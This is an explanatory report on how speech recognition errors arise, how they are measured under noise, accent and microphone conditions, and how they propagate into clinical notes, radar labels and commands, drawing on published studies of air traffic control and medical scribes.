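# Speech recognition errors in safety-critical work: how they arise, spread and are caught

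## How speech recognition works and where safety depends on it

In automatic speech recognition (ASR), software called a speech recognizer turns recorded speech into text. Phones and subtitling services use it every day, and a wrong word there is usually a brief annoyance. Air traffic controllers, doctors, ambulance crews and drivers also have uses for it, and in their work the text may become an altitude on a radar display, a dose in a patient's record or a command to a vehicle. A recognizer's mistakes follow from the way it works, so anyone who has to judge one for these uses needs some idea of how it produces text from speech.

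### From a spoken sentence to text

A controller who says "descend flight level two four zero" is sending an aircraft down to about 24,000 feet. The microphone captures the instruction as a sound wave, which the recognizer first reduces to acoustic features, a compact numerical description of the sound. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for Whisper, OpenAI's widely copied recognizer. Whisper measures the wave 16,000 times per second and groups the measurements into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. For each window, it records the energy in each of 80 frequency bands. A three-second instruction produces about 300 windows and 24,000 numbers.

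A neural network called the encoder then reworks these numbers so that the description of each moment also reflects the sounds around it. A decoder turns the result into words, usually produced in pieces, by weighing both how well a word fits the sound and how likely anyone was to say it.

Older recognizers kept the two apart. In the classical design that Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, take as their starting point, an acoustic model scores the sound, a language model scores the wording, and a search combines them by Bayes' rule. It picks the word sequence W for which

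P(sound | W) × P(W)

is largest. Some invented numbers show what this does. Suppose the sound fits "four" fifty times better than "five", while past traffic makes "two five zero" three times as common as "two four zero". The sound wins and the recognizer writes "four". Now let engine noise blur the word until the sound fits "four" only twice as well. Expectation outweighs it by three to two, and the text reads "descend flight level two five zero". It is a perfectly ordinary instruction. The expectations that repair a blurred word on most days also choose the replacement when the repair goes wrong, and they choose one that fits.

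Most current recognizers use a single network to learn both how words sound and which words are likely, tasks that earlier systems split between separate parts. Designs still differ in how much the likelihood of words influences the transcript.

Frame-by-frame models follow the sound most closely. The usual version, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), chooses a letter or word piece, or a blank, at each time step. It then merges immediate repeats and drops the blanks, so s, blank, e, e, blank, e becomes "see". Given the encoder's output, CTC makes each choice independently of the others, which Prabhavalkar and colleagues identify as a strong assumption. The transducer, a closely related model, relaxes this assumption by taking into account the words it has already produced. With a suitable encoder, both can produce text while the speaker is still talking.

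Even in a CTC model, the encoder makes the output depend partly on which words are likely. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) describes a CTC model whose later layers receive predictions made partway through the network. In one stage of training, the model also learns from the word predictions of a large language model (a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next).

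Whisper, a sequence-generating model, produces the transcript piece by piece, basing each piece on the whole encoded recording and everything it has produced so far. Radford and colleagues call its decoder an "audio-conditional language model". In practice, this meant that early versions tended to output plausible but almost always wrong speaker names, because many of the internet transcripts in the training data included such names. The team removed this behavior with further training. But nothing in the design ties each word to its own stretch of sound, so the model can still hallucinate, meaning it can output words that correspond to nothing in the speech.

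The newest recognizers pass the encoder's output through a small connecting network to a large language model already trained on text alone. Kingsbury and colleagues note that the language model takes up a lot of memory and that generating text piece by piece is slow. However, it has learned much more about which words are likely to occur together. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models across the three designs and concluded that stronger word prediction compensates better for added noise. This benefit comes from the same guessing that produced "two five zero" above.

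Users can also give some recognizers a list of expected terms, such as contacts, drug names or callsigns (the spoken identifiers of aircraft, such as "speed bird two thousand"). The recognizer then raises the score of anything on the list. This helps with rare names, which recognizers handle badly. The known side effect is over-biasing. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of oral-history transcription, defines this as the insertion of listed items that are absent from the audio.

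Air traffic control takes the idea furthest. *Tower controllers reduce workload with enhanced speech recognition*, from SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, describes a system that predicts a controller's likely next commands from radar data, flight plans, weather and routes, and steers the recognizer towards them. According to SESAR JU, this raises the share of commands recognized and reduces errors. It should also make the remaining errors more likely to be commands that would have made sense.

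In such a system, a second program converts the text into air traffic concepts, here a command type (descend) and a value (flight level 240) for a particular callsign. It then shows the result on a screen for the controller to accept or correct. The corresponding tool in medicine is the ambient scribe, which records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note with a language model.

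### Counting the errors

To score a recognizer, testers need a reference transcript from someone who has listened carefully. Software lines up the two texts with the fewest possible edits and counts them. A substitution puts a wrong word in place of the spoken one, a deletion leaves a spoken word out, and an insertion adds a word that nobody said. With S, D and I for the three counts and N for the number of words actually spoken, the word error rate is

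WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a recognizer transcribes "descend flight level two four zero" as "descend flight level two five zero", it has substituted one word in six, so the WER is 1/6, or 16.7%. The altitude is also wrong by 1,000 feet, the usual vertical separation between aircraft at that height. Transcribing it as "descend to flight level two four zero" would give the same WER, because one word was inserted, but the instruction would be unchanged. WER weights every word equally, so it doesn't distinguish critical errors, which are those that change an action or a safety-relevant fact such as a number, a negation, a drug name or a callsign.

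The WER also depends on scoring conventions. If the scorer writes the level as a single item, 240, the sentence has four words and the same mistake produces a WER of 25%. Radford and colleagues found that standardizing harmless differences in style before scoring cut the WER by up to half on several test sets. Insertions increase the numerator of the fraction but not the denominator, so a WER can exceed 100%.

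The word error rate is also easily confused with the share of documents that contain an error. If a recognizer gets one word in a hundred wrong, and the errors fall independently, about 70% of 120-word notes will contain at least one error. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026), a review of 32 studies of clinical documentation, appears to confuse the two measures. Its introduction reports that 71% of speech-recognized emergency notes in one study had at least one error, but its results list 71% for emergency notes among the word error rates, apparently the same figure.

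The best recognizers now score well on general English. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) maintain the *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a public comparison that covered 86 systems on 27 March 2026. Its test recordings come from audiobooks, meetings, talks, company earnings calls and the European Parliament, but not from cockpit radio or patient care. The best average WER was 5.42%. The top places went mostly to models with a sequence-generating decoder or a language model. The best CTC model came 34th with 7.40%, but processed audio about five times as fast as the leader. By early September, Kingsbury and colleagues had a CTC model that they put only 0.7% behind the top system, so a buyer who needs speed now gives up less accuracy for it, at least on recordings of this sort.

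### Who uses it, and why checking is hard

Air traffic controllers speak their instructions over the radio and must also keep each aircraft's radar label, the small block of text beside its symbol on the screen, up to date. Without speech recognition, they do this by mouse and keyboard. A recognizer can fill in the label from the spoken instructions. When Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues tried this with controllers in a simulation, the system recognized 92.5% of commands and got 2.4% wrong (it presumably offered nothing for most of the remaining 5%), and the number of wrong or missing label entries fell by half. Controllers also make mistakes when they enter labels by hand, so the fair comparison is between the recognizer's errors and theirs.

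A recognition error here can leave the label showing 250 for an aircraft on its way to 240, and anyone who plans by the label is then using the wrong number. The error does not reach the pilot, who hears the controller's voice. Commercial products are arriving. ETN's *Tekoäly alkaa tulkita lentäjän ja lennonjohdon välistä radioliikennettä*, a Finnish trade report, covers a 2026 system from the electronics company Rohde & Schwarz. The company says the system updates labels from speech and flags mismatches between an instruction and the pilot's readback, the spoken repetition that lets the controller check that the pilot heard the instruction correctly.

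In clinics, doctors dictate notes or let an ambient scribe listen in. The errors that Atiku and colleagues collected mostly involve small words. Radiology reports confused left with right, and had "one" where the doctor had said "none". Recognizers almost never transcribed the heart drug metoprolol succinate correctly. In one evaluation, two commercial systems lost or distorted over 90% of sounds like "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which many patients use to answer questions about their symptoms. A wrong side, a nonexistent finding or a missing "no" can mislead the next doctor.

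An ambulance record holds the same kind of information (drug, dose, time and allergies), and the crew gathers it while treating someone in a moving vehicle. The closest evidence in the review comes from emergency triage, where speech recognition was far less accurate for yes/no answers and coded fields than for numerical measurements. A wrong "no" under allergies would reach the hospital in the patient's record.

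AVweb's *ForeFlight to Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions* reports that Jeppesen ForeFlight, which makes a flight app for pilots, and the aircraft company Archer Aviation plan to show controllers' transmissions as text on an iPad in the cockpit. The project is in early testing, and the companies have released no accuracy figures. A wrong digit in the text would give the pilot written support for an altitude that nobody assigned. Spoken commands in an aircraft or a car leave even less chance to catch an error, because the recognized words can set a radio frequency or a destination without producing a document that someone could review first.

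People use speech recognition in all these settings because their hands and eyes are busy. The controller is watching traffic, the doctor is examining a patient, and the driver is looking at the road. But checking a transcript means reading it, so the user must either look away from the task, check later, when memory of the exact words has faded, or skip the check. Having the system read the text aloud leaves the eyes free, but it takes time and occupies ears that may be needed for the radio.

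The effort of checking the output depends on the amount of text. A radar label has a few short fields, while a clinical note is much longer. Helmke's *Safety and Workload Benefits of Automatic Speech Understanding for Radar Label Updates* reports that speech recognition cuts the time spent updating labels by more than a third, even when verification is included. For clinical notes, Atiku and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which speech recognition made documentation 16% to 18% slower than typing, and other studies in which it was faster but moved the work from writing to checking. They also report that independent audits tend to find more errors than users notice. A user's impression of accuracy is therefore weak evidence, and probably weakest where the user is busiest.

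Three difficulties recur throughout this subject. First, the system does not flag many recognition errors, and they look plausible in the transcript because the decoder favours wording that makes sense. Second, error rates depend heavily on conditions, so a figure from one setting is a poor guide to another. AVweb reports that researchers at Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, measured a WER of about 80% on aviation radio with a conventional model and brought it below 15% by adapting the model. The best WER in the public comparison was 5.42%. Third, a fault in one model can affect all its users at once. Srivastav and colleagues count 32% of the open models in their comparison as derived from Whisper. The Archer model planned for pilots' iPads is also due to go to a contractor that runs more than 100 air traffic facilities, for searching and reviewing radio transcripts, according to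 AVweb's *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology*. If that model handles a particular number or accent poorly, the pilot's display and the contractor's later review could both get the same word wrong.

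## Measuring errors under the conditions of use

A recognizer's score on audiobooks tells an ambulance service very little. A test "in noise" tells it more, but only if the tester says how much noise there was. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the speech with the power of the background noise, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise)

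At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, speech and noise have equal power. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −2 dB the noise has about 1.6 times the power of the speech.

To make test audio at a chosen SNR, a tester takes a clean recording of speech and a recording of noise and measures the power of each, which is the average of the squared sample values. The tester then multiplies every noise sample by

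g = √( P_speech / (P_noise × 10^(SNR/10)) )

and adds the result to the speech. If the speech has a power of 0.04 and the noise 0.01, g is 2 for a mix at 0 dB and about 0.63 for a mix at 10 dB.

Pauses can distort this calculation. In a recording that is half silence, the average power over the whole file is half the power while someone is talking, so a mix labelled 0 dB has an SNR of 3 dB during the words, which makes the test easier than labelled. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *When De-noising Hurts*, a report from the Indian medical software company EkaCare, by measuring power only over the non-silent stretches.

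Verbal labels for noise don help in comparing tests, so a buyer should ask for the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. The EkaCare team calls 10 dB "severe noise", while the ambulance benchmark described below goes down to −2 dB, where the noise is about 16 times as powerful relative to the speech.

### Noise and other voices

Steady noise hides the weakest speech sounds first, and these are often the consonants that distinguish two words. For example, only the final "k" separates "oxygen mask" from "oxygen mass". When noise covers it, the recognizer has to rely more on how likely each phrase is.

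The most detailed test of ambulance conditions so far is *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* by Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025), the source of the real error "oxygen mass". They used text-to-speech software to voice 99 synthetic German emergency dialogues, then mixed in four kinds of noise: indoor chatter, road traffic, a large crowded space such as a train station, and the inside of an ambulance with engine and siren. They added each kind at five levels, with signal-to-noise ratios of roughly 18, 13, 8, 3 and −2 dB. They ran the resulting 1,980 recordings through six recognizers: the commercial Swiss system recapp, three versions of Whisper, the open offline model Vosk, and RescueSpeech, a Whisper model with further training on German rescue dialogues.

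Besides the WER, they calculated a medical word error rate, which counts only errors that involve diagnoses, procedures or drug names. They then estimated how much each condition adds to both rates, averaged over everything else in the test. In percentage points, Moser and colleagues found:

| Change in condition | Added WER | Added medical WER |
|---|---|---|
| SNR of 13 dB instead of 18 dB | 0.4 | 0.4 |
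| SNR of 8 dB instead of 18 dB | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| SNR of 3 dB instead of 18 dB | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| SNR of −2 dB instead of 18 dB | 19.6 | 16.7 |
| Crowded public space instead of road traffic | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Ambulance interior instead of road traffic | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Indoor chatter instead of road traffic | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Noise adds few errors until the signal-to-noise ratio falls to about 8 dB, and below that errors climb quickly. A vendor who stops testing at 8 dB could honestly report that noise hardly matters. Noise from the crowded space caused far more errors than traffic noise at the same levels. These are average effects, so a particular recognizer in a particular type of noise may do a good deal worse than the table suggests.

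recapp had the fewest errors, with the Turbo version of Whisper 2.6 points behind on both measures. RescueSpeech, the only model trained specifically on rescue speech, came last, 51.8 points behind on WER and 34.4 on medical terms. Moser and colleagues put this down mainly to its training set of less than two hours. recapp also derives from Whisper, but its developers trained it further on several thousand hours of Swiss and standard German. "Trained on emergency speech" therefore means little without the number of hours and some idea of how varied the speakers were.

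The medical word error rate is useful, but it is narrower than a count of critical errors. Its list of diagnoses, procedures and drugs leaves out phrases such as "no pulse" and "short of breath", and it won't catch a wrong number or a lost negation. The team also used a language model to score how close each transcript was to the original in overall meaning. At −2 dB this score fell by only 0.041, which they take as a sign that the core meaning mostly survived. That seems too generous, because the score covers a whole dialogue, about 1,670 words on average, and would barely change if "intravenous" became "intranasal", another error they found. The score also doesn't measure whether noise changes the clinical conclusion.

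Other voices cause a different problem, because the recognizer transcribes them too. If a colleague says "ten milligrams" to someone else, the transcript may include a clear phrase that belongs to another patient. The chatter in the ambulance benchmark did little harm, but it was sporadic background talk, so we can't infer from it what happens when a relative stands next to the microphone and answers for the patient. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six tools for primary care in Canada, found that side conversations and additional speakers affected the accuracy of both transcripts and notes.

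### Distance, radio and masks

In the open, each doubling of the distance between mouth and microphone lowers the speech level by about 6 dB, while the background noise stays the same. Indoors, reverberation also blurs the speech, because late reflections of one sound off the walls overlap the next. In *LOTUSDIS* (2025), a collection of Thai meeting recordings, the word error rate was 21.59% with nearby microphones and 49.54% with distant ones. Moving a microphone is cheap, so it makes sense to settle its position before comparing recognizers.

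Aviation radio damages speech in several ways at once. It passes little above about 3,000 hertz, and much of what distinguishes an "s" from an "f" is higher than that. Whisper's input extends to 8,000 hertz, so radio speech lacks part of the signal that a model trained mostly on wide-band recordings learned from. Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, also cite static, interference, echo and fast talking. Aviation radio uses amplitude modulation, which lets in more noise than FM but is less likely to let a strong transmission block a weaker one.

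The beginning of a message is also lost if a controller presses the transmit button and starts talking slightly before the radio is sending. An instruction normally opens with the callsign, so the missing syllable may be the one that identifies the aircraft. A recognizer connected directly to the controller's headset avoids both this problem and radio noise, but one in the cockpit gets only the audio the radio received, so results from one setup don't carry over to the other.

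Masks muffle the higher frequencies and therefore some of the same consonants. In 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration compared 11 ambient scribes with human note-takers in a test that included masks, background noise and accented speech. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* cites the paper as *Rapid evaluation of artificial intelligence technology used for ambient dictation in primary care*, in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The team recorded five simulated primary care visits with trained actors as patients. For each visit, the 11 tools and three clinicians wrote notes from the same recording, and six raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The scale covers ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organization, for a maximum of 50 points, according to The Hospitalist.

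Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a repost of a press report, has the scores for all five visits:

| Visit | Condition | Human notes | AI notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician masked | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | None of these | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
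| Pharmacy consultation | Accented patient | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Accented patient and clinician | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The humans got their best score on the noisy visit, so people could evidently understand the recording. The tools averaged about two points out of five per quality on the same visit. This is strong evidence, though from a single recording, that a scribe tool may fail in noise that a clinician can cope with.

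The evidence is weaker for masks. The tools were 7.4 points behind with masks, but they were already 5.6 points behind on the heart failure visit, which had neither masks nor added noise. Each condition also used a different clinical case, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap came from the mask and how much from chest pain being harder to write up. And because the scores are for finished notes, a low score could come from a bad transcript or from a language model's bad summary of a good one.

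The gaps for accented speech were small and not statistically significant, but this is weak reassurance because there were three human notes per visit and only a few accented speakers.

### Changes in the speaker's voice

People involuntarily speak louder in noise, and their voices change in other ways too. This is called the Lombard effect. In *Mandarin Lombard Flavor Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) recorded Mandarin speakers in background noise between 30 and 80 dBA (decibels weighted for human hearing) and found four distinct kinds of speech. Speech recorded at one noise level is therefore a poor substitute for speech at another. *Voice Conversion for Lombard Speaking Style* (2025) notes that the effect also depends on the speaker and on feedback from the listener.

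The Lombard effect, the change in how people speak when there is noise, may be stronger in air traffic clearances and drug orders than in ordinary speech. *Exploring Sentence Type Effects on the Lombard Effect and Intelligibility Enhancement* (2023) compared natural sentences with sentences that have a fixed pattern and unpredictable words, and found larger changes in the fixed-pattern sentences. Clearances and drug orders also usually follow a fixed structure and contain numbers that are hard to predict.

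Testers usually mix noise with speech recorded in a quiet room, which misses all this. The result sounds like a person speaking calmly next to a siren. It is difficult to say whether that makes the test too hard or too easy, because real speakers would be louder, which improves the SNR, but their voices might also be less like the recognizer's training data. Testers can avoid the problem by playing the noise to the speaker through closed headphones. The voice then changes as it would in the field, the microphone still picks up clean speech, and the tester can add noise afterwards at any SNR.

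Stress and exertion are harder to reproduce. A paramedic who gives a report during chest compressions runs out of breath mid-phrase, and a patient in pain may barely form words. Moser and colleagues list distress, pain and impaired speech among the factors that could raise error rates in real recordings. Their synthetic voices had none of these, so the benchmark doesn't measure their effect.

Accent, by contrast, has some striking numbers, at least in air traffic control. Wee and colleagues, who work for Singapore's air force, trained two Whisper models further on Southeast Asian air traffic speech. They tested them on held-out recordings from the same collection and on two public ones: ATCO2, which consists of real radio traffic, and ATCOSIM, which contains German, Swiss and French speakers in simulated control rooms. These are some of their results, as WER:

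| Model | ATCO2 | ATCOSIM | Southeast Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large v3, no further training | 79.0% | 80.4% | 93.4% |
| Whisper Large v3, trained on ATCO2 | 37.6% | 46.3% | 55.3% |
| Whisper Small, trained on Southeast Asian speech | 57.4% | 51.1% | 9.8% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo, trained on Southeast Asian speech | 51.5% | 41.1% | 11.8% |

A small model with 37 hours of local training data made fewer than one error per ten words on local recordings and more than five per ten on recordings from elsewhere. Wee and colleagues mention that an earlier project reduced the word error rate on ATCOSIM to 1.19% by training on that collection, whereas the model trained on ATCO2 has a rate of 46.3% there.

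These gaps can't be attributed to accent alone, because the collections also differ in their place names, phrasing and radio quality, and the Singapore team cleaned its own recordings with a noise filter. Some of the very high figures for untrained models may come from the way those models write numbers. Whatever the causes, a buyer can learn almost nothing about errors on their own traffic from a figure measured on another region's.

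Local training can also do damage. Wee and colleagues describe an Airbus model that became worse on accents it had already learned when its developers added Chinese-accented speech. After any such update, the groups that used to work well need testing again. (Whether several vendors' products fail the same group of speakers is a different matter, which a test of one product can't answer.)

### Whether to clean the sound first

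It seems obvious that removing noise before recognition should help. With most current recognizers it does the opposite.

A typical noise suppressor splits sound into short time segments and frequency bands, estimates how much of each piece is speech, and turns down the rest. If it misclassifies a soft consonant as noise, it removes the consonant. It also leaves small distortions that, unlike ordinary noise, were probably rare in the recognizer's training data.

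Chondhekar and colleagues tested noise suppression on 500 mock consultations, both as recorded and under nine noise conditions. They ran each version through four recognizers, with and without a widely used suppressor called MetricGAN+. Suppression made recognition worse in all 40 combinations of recognizer and audio condition. For Whisper with hospital background noise at 10 dB, the WER rose from 8.82% to 25.83%, not counting harmless differences such as "5mg" and "five milligrams". Even without added noise, suppression raised the WER by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. The study covers only one suppressor, and EkaCare has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells a scribe and developed the recognizer that performed best.

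Independent results point the same way, however. de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, tried five suppressors on speech at SNRs between −2.5 and 10 dB and had 20 people transcribe the same material. The figures below are word accuracy, which is 100% minus the WER:

| Listener or recognizer | Noisy speech | With the best suppressor | With the worst suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
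| People | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| QuartzNet (small CTC model) | 58.2% | 72.7% | 59.7% |
| wav2vec2 (larger CTC model) | 70.2% | 81.1% | 68.5% |
| Parakeet (transducer) | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |

Noise suppression helped the two older models, which handle noise badly on their own, but the two models trained on very large, varied collections of speech did worse with it. Human listeners also did worse with suppressed audio, so anyone who replays audio to check a transcript should have the unprocessed recording.

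Speech that sounds cleaner after noise suppression isn't necessarily easier to recognize either. The suppressor with the highest automatic quality score in this test was the worst for people and for nearly all the recognizers. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026), which deals with speech recorded inside noisy scanners, also warns against relying on predicted sound quality. Its denoiser raised the WER in 13 of 15 comparisons. Software that removes reverberation can also increase errors. In *LOTUSDIS*, it raised the WER from 21.59% to 35.92% for nearby microphones and from 49.54% to 56.12% for distant ones. Training the recognizer on speech recorded at many distances worked better.

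There is a middle way for systems that need some suppression. *Reducing the Gap Between Pretrained Speech Enhancement and Recognition Models* (2025) describes how to mix part of the original sound back in:

mixed signal = ω × noisy signal + (1 − ω) × cleaned signal

where ω lies between 0 and 1. A higher value restores more of the lost speech, along with more of the noise. The right setting depends on the recognizer, so it has to come from a test.

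Many users have noise suppression running without knowing it. Chondhekar and colleagues note that operating systems often apply it by default to help human listeners on calls. A test that feeds sound files straight into the recognizer skips this step, so testers should play or speak the material into the actual device, once with suppression on and once with it off.

### Building a test grid

Since noise, microphone, speaker and task can all change the error rate, and can make each other worse, a useful test varies them systematically. For an ambulance service, the grid might look like this:

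| Dimension | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Noise | Parked with the engine off; driving; driving with siren; crowded station |
| Microphone | Headset; phone at the collar; tablet on the wall |
| Speaker | Standard accent; regional dialect; other first language; wearing a mask |
| Task | Drug and dose; yes/no questions about allergies; free handover report |

That makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 combinations. With 50 test phrases in each, the service would need 7,200 recordings, more than most could make. But three microphones can record the same person at the same time, and the service can mix in noise afterwards. Only the 12 combinations of speaker and task then need separate sessions, which takes 600 spoken phrases. Recording each phrase twice, once in quiet and once with noise in the speaker's headphones, captures the Lombard effect and brings the total to 1,200.

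The SNRs should be measured in the vehicle itself, with each microphone in its place. With the siren on, the SNR may be 15 dB at the headset microphone but 0 dB at the one on the wall. The wording should stay the same across conditions, because otherwise the test has the same weakness as the 11-scribe comparison, which used a different visit for each condition. Each group also needs several speakers, because one person's result can't represent a group such as "regional dialect". Noisy versions of the same dialogue don't count as separate dialogues, however many there are. Moser and colleagues adjusted their statistics for this because each dialogue appeared in 20 conditions.

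Test scripts should include the awkward parts of real work. *Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters* is a good model. Its ten scripted consultations include a companion who joins in, a nurse who interrupts, a patient who avoids the question and a speaker of the Gronings dialect.

The results should stay separate for each combination, since an average can hide the one that matters. Suppose 90% of a crew's speech is in quiet surroundings with a WER of 4%, and 10% is in heavy noise with a WER of 40%. The average is

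0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6%

which describes neither situation. The quiet speech is almost twice as good as that and the noisy speech five times as bad, and more than half of all errors come from the noisy tenth. A service that works in noise 30% of the time would get an average of 14.8% from the very same recognizer. If crews also tend to give drugs while the siren is on, the noisy part contains more than its share of doses, and even a correctly weighted average understates the danger.

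Rare breakdowns also distort averages. Whisper sometimes gets stuck and repeats itself, and de Oliveira and colleagues saw word accuracy as low as −2061% on a single recording, or more than 21 errors for every word spoken. They capped the WER at 100% to keep such cases from dominating their averages. That is reasonable when comparing suppressors, but a safety test should also count the breakdowns and report them separately, because a capped average makes them look like any other bad transcript.

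### Simulated noise and field recordings

Mixed audio is useful because the tester knows exactly what the speaker said and what changed between two recordings. If the error rate jumps when the only difference is 5 dB of noise, the noise caused the increase. Testers can also create rare conditions on demand, such as a siren during an allergy question.

It can't provide the error rate in service, because it usually leaves out raised voices, overloaded microphones and patients in distress. Synthetic speech is even less realistic, and may make the measured error rate too high or too low. Moser and colleagues think that their computer voices may have made some of the material harder to recognise than natural speech, while the absence of distress and microphone problems made it easier.

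Field recordings contain all these conditions in their true proportions, along with problems that nobody thought to put in the grid. But they rarely show which condition caused an error, because sirens, shouting and distant microphones tend to occur together. Dangerous combinations may occur only a few times in months of audio. Moser and colleagues note that real recordings from emergency care are still very rare, and they need consent and the removal of personal details.

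Field audio also lacks a script, so someone has to work out what the speaker said. In the worst recordings, even a human transcriber can't make out the words. Testers who drop those passages remove the speech that the recognizer is most likely to get wrong, so they should at least report how much they left out. Using a recognizer to write the reference transcript makes the results look better than they are. When de Oliveira and colleagues replaced the true text with each model's own transcript of the clean recording, measured accuracy rose by about two points.

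A sensible order is to run the simulated grid first, to find the combinations of conditions in which the recognizer fails, and then to collect field recordings, with extra effort on those combinations. The field recordings also show how often each combination occurs, and these frequencies can be used to weight any average. If the simulated and field results differ for the same combination, the field result is the better guide to what users will get, and the difference is a reason to look for something the simulation left out.

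## Tracing a misheard word to the action it changes

The word error rate (WER) gives a missing "um" the same weight as a missing "not", so testers judging safety have to trace errors into whatever comes after the transcript, such as a clinical note, a radar label or a command. Engineers call the spread of errors into later steps error propagation.

### Why the word error rate is a poor guide to harm

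In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had clinicians judge real recognition errors. The errors came from 21 phone calls between an automated agent and patients after cataract surgery, and from 21 mock primary care consultations. A different commercial recognizer transcribed each set. The team picked 298 passages where the transcript differed from the patient's actual words. For each one, two clinicians decided whether someone reading only the transcript would have understood the patient's condition differently and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant.

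Most of the errors made no difference. The WER of a passage correlated poorly with the clinicians' ratings, as did a range of other automatic measures, including some that compare meaning. For example, "there is some extra bleeding" and "there isn't some extra bleeding" share four of five words and the same topic, so software that measures similarity would rate them as close, but they would lead a surgeon to opposite conclusions.

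The clinicians didn't always agree with each other either, giving the same rating in 79% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). Most disagreements were about whether an error had no impact or a minimal one. After the clinicians settled their differences, the team tuned a language model's instructions to reproduce the agreed ratings. The model matched those ratings on 90% of 50 pairs set aside for testing. That is good enough for sorting large numbers of errors, but the test was small, and several of the researchers work for Ufonia, the company behind the phone agent.

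These ratings apply when a clinician reads the transcript. With an ambient scribe, a language model processes the transcript first, and the clinician may see only the resulting note. The model may ignore a serious error, repair it from context, or turn a small error into a big one, and the only way to find out is to run the model on the transcript.

### Comparing actions instead of words

The procedure is a paired test, because it compares two versions of the same case:

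1. Write down the correct action for each test sentence or dialogue, with help from people who do the job.
2. Freeze every step after the recognizer, including the language model's version, instructions and settings, and the form it fills in.
3. Run the correct transcript through these steps and record the result.
4. Change one thing. Either edit a word in the transcript, or add noise to the audio and let the recognizer make its own mistakes.
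5. Run the changed version and compare both results with the correct action.

The first step matters because the later software can fail even on a perfect transcript. If the tester assumed the software's output from that transcript was correct, those failures would not be counted.

Each pair has one of four outcomes. Both versions may give the right action, or both may fail. The change may turn a right action into a wrong one, which makes the pair "harmed", or it may accidentally turn a wrong action into a right one, which makes it "rescued". With H harmed and R rescued pairs out of N, the net loss is

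loss = (H − R) / N

A safety test should also report H on its own, because a lucky rescue in one pair does not help the patient or aircraft in a harmed pair.

Editing the transcript shows exactly which word changed the action, but not how often a recognizer would make that mistake. Adding noise to the audio produces mistakes that the recognizer really makes, but often several at once, so it's hard to tell which one changed the action.

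The tester should also run some unchanged transcripts several times, because language models can give different answers to identical input, even on their most predictable setting. If the unchanged transcripts produce different actions in 3% of cases, a 4% difference between clean and noisy versions is little evidence that the errors changed the actions.

Clinical notes are harder to compare than commands because two notes can word the same facts differently. *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation* (Latif, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting each note into single facts and checking those. The clinical stress test below uses a similar method.

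### A stress test of clinical scribes

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, applied the paired method to 272 simulated consultations from five specialties, about 52 hours of English speech. They kept a clean version of each recording and made noisy versions by adding either background speech or ambient sound from offices, cafeterias and traffic, at signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) of 15, 10 and 5 dB. Whisper large-v3 transcribed each version. Qwen3-235B, a large language model whose settings stayed the same throughout, then turned each transcript into a structured note with a triage category and safety flags.

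A second language model, GPT-5.2, extracted the facts from accurate human transcripts, and physicians corrected its list. GPT-5.2 then scored every note from 1 to 5 against the corrected list. A note that scored 1 or 2 counted as "unsafe", meaning that it contained at least one major error that could plausibly increase risk, such as a wrong number or a missing warning sign.

The results for ambient noise were as follows, with the number of dialogues worked out from the published percentages:

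| Audio | WER | Dialogues with a negation error | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.54% | 19.1% (52) | 13.6% (37) |
| Ambient noise, 15 dB | 17.25% | 20.2% (55) | 27.2% (74) |
| Ambient noise, 10 dB | 18.02% | 26.1% (71) | 25.7% (70) |
| Ambient noise, 5 dB | 20.63% | 39.7% (108) | 40.4% (110) |

Mild noise raised the WER by only 0.71 percentage points, but the number of unsafe notes doubled. A buyer who looked only at the WER or the triage category, which stayed the same in 93% of dialogues, would have missed this increase. Background speech was far more harmful, with 66.9% of notes unsafe at 15 dB and 91.5% at 5 dB.

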